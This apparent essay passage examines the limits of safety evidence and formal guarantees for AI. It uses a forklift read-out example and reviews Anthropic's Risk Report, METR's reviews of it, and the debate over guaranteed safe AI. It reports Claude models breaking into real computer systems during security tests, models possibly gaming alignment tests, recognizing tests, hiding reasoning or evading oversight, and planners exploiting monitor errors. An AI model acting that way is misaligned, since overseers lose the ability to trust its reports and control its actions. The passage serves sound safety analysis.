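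The true risk may be much lower, because many errors are harmless. For instance, the forklift may need to fail to detect a person five steps in a row before it is too late to stop. Whether the forklift is safe then depends on how the errors are distributed. In each row below, the read-out is wrong in 0.1% of all steps.

| How errors occur | Runs with any error | Runs with five errors in a row |
|---|---|---|
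| Independently at each step | 9.5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| In bursts of 20 steps | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |
| Throughout an affected run | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| In the worst pattern for each column | 10% | 2% |

Correlated errors affect fewer runs, but they make repeated observations much less useful, because a patch of glare or an unusual coat can cause the same error in every frame. An engineer who assumes the errors are independent would conclude that five misses in a row practically never happen, when they could occur in 2% of runs.

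Errors can also be correlated across concepts. The version of Raman and colleagues' method for imperfect predictors assumes that errors are independent. At 95% accuracy, two states that differ in one concept get different predictions with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. If they differ in three concepts, the chance that all three predictors fail to separate them is 0.095³, or less than 0.1%. But if glare affects all three predictors in the same way, the chance could be as high as 9.5%.

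The read-out's error rate also depends on the policy, because the policy determines which states the agent visits. Suppose the read-out is wrong 10% of the time on wet, reflective floors and never elsewhere. If wet floors make up 1% of the test steps, the measured error rate is 0.1%. A new policy might route the agent through the wet aisles for 30% of its steps because they are usually empty. The error rate would then rise to 3%, or about three errors per run instead of one in every ten runs.

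Choosing actions according to the read-out makes this worse. Suppose a planner considers 50 routes, all of which pass too close to a person, and takes any route for which the read-out gives no warning. If the read-out misses the danger on each route with an independent probability of 0.1%, the planner has a 4.9% chance of finding a dangerous route that passes, about 49 times the error rate for a single route. Training can have the same effect if it rewards a policy for avoiding warnings. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in telling whether training has simply taught language models to game the alignment tests that companies report.

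### Situations that the evidence leaves out

Suppose the engineers prove their claim for the main hall, where every read-out works well. In one run out of 200, the forklift enters a cold store, where its camera lens fogs up. Unless they can bound the risk there, they have to add the full 0.5% to the error budget, and 0.5% is five times the verifier's original bound. They could instead exclude the cold store from the claim, but then something has to keep the forklift out.

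The security tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems are an example of missing coverage, because a misconfiguration had connected the supposed simulation to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company afterward looked for such incidents, first by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. This search found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts with internet access, one of which contained a fourth.

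Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The new search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but four cases are too few to measure what share of incidents the search misses. A search that finds four out of four independent cases could still have a true detection rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence.

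### Predicates that change their meaning

A vocabulary can meet every condition on the day of the test and fail after an update. Suppose one activation in the forklift's network represents "person in the aisle" and another represents "wet floor". The read-out for a person fires when the first activation is above 0.5. Retraining then swaps the two activations. If the next layer's weights swap to match, the forklift acts exactly as before, so tests of its behavior can't detect the change. But the read-out labeled "person in the aisle" now detects wet floors.

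Real retraining is unlikely to produce such a neat swap, but the example shows that unchanged behavior doesn't imply unchanged read-outs. A new version of the network therefore requires new tests of the labels, just as a new SAE or threshold does. New inputs can also change what a read-out means, even if the network stays the same. For instance, a read-out that detects orange vests can serve as a detector of people while the staff wear those vests, but it will stop working if they change uniforms.

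### Claims that people misunderstand

Suppose the proof defines a person as an adult who is standing or walking, and only such people enter the warehouse. The claim is true and covers everyone there. But the definition is hard to find among 120 predicates, and the warehouse manager reads only "the forklift never hits a person". If she then invites a school class to visit, she may not realize that the proof doesn't cover the children.

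The manager needs to understand what counts as harm, where the claim applies and what would make it invalid. She doesn't need to understand every auxiliary predicate, because a computer can check the proof. She also needs to be able to check the evidence or have someone independent check it. Cotra argues that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that others can clearly confirm or refute.

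### The dispute over formal guarantees

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could meet these conditions for the harms that worry them most. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. It proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee could be a proof, a bound on a probability or an estimate that approaches a true bound with more computation.

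Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A system might also recognize tests and behave differently in them, and someone could plant a backdoor that is computationally infeasible to find. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

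They acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are difficult to formalize, and suggest using several specifications at once or a probability distribution over them. They also see a use for interpretability. If two components fail independently, each with probability 1/n, both fail with probability 1/n². Dividing a network into parts that researchers understand might allow similar calculations within a single model. These calculations depend on independence. In the forklift example, two detectors that each miss one person in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their errors were independent, but one in 1,000 if glare made both miss the same people.

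Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues the opposing view that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover was free of certain kinds of internal faults, but they didn't prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so removing every software fault would leave about 80% of the risk.

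Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier might need to simulate its effects on a human body of 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such proofs would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety, partly because systems limited to such tools couldn't compete with more general ones.

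A commenter on Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objected that Dickson criticizes a much broader proposal than the actual ones, which include narrow guarantees such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. In a reply there, one of the proponents added that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of trying to verify existing ones, and predicted that more capable AI will make formal methods both more necessary and easier to use.

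Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the obstacles are fundamental, not just practical. One of its arguments is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves all cases efficiently. This alone doesn't rule out useful proofs, since solvers often succeed in verifying small ReLU networks even though that problem is also very hard in the worst case.

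Both sides accept that a proof holds only relative to a model. They disagree about whether a model can allow for everything that might happen and still be precise enough to prove something useful. Proving that the DNA synthesizer never makes a sequence on a list of prohibited ones requires no simulation of the body, but the list may leave out a dangerous sequence. Restricting it to sequences known to be harmless is safer, but would prevent a lot of legitimate research. Similarly, a forklift that stops whenever anything moves nearby is easier to prove safe than one that has to recognize people, but it moves less. Narrow guarantees are therefore realistic where people can accept such restrictions. The critics have a stronger case against open-ended claims, such as that a general-purpose language model will never help cause a catastrophe.

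### What Anthropic's safety claim rested on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a company currently argues for a safety claim. One section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to an organization's systems might sabotage the organization's work or decisions. The eight main claims in the argument use words such as "unlikely" and "low" instead of a bound that a verifier could check.

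Several of these claims raise the same issues as the forklift example. One is that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient, which is the condition that the vocabulary can express the harm. Another is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to evade Anthropic's oversight. Much of the argument depends on this second claim, because a lack of observed sabotage is good evidence only if Anthropic would probably have noticed it. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, that some misalignment may appear only in contexts that are hard to find, and that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

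On October 20, METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

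An argument from limited capabilities avoids many problems with concepts and read-outs, because if a model can't carry out a plan, nobody needs to know whether it represents one. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, so a company that relies on it needs another argument ready before it becomes too weak.

The review also shows why access to evidence matters. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers without those examples could have reached a more favorable conclusion. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions.

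METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers a different threat and draws on much more non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold works as a predicate only if people can agree on when it has been crossed, and here the company and its evaluator disagreed despite looking at much of the same evidence.

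In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR suspected that other misaligned behaviors had gone undetected, and recommended more research on whether the model recognizes tests and hides misaligned reasoning. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence doesn't depend on interpreting the model's activations, but it is available only after release and covers only harms that people would already have noticed.
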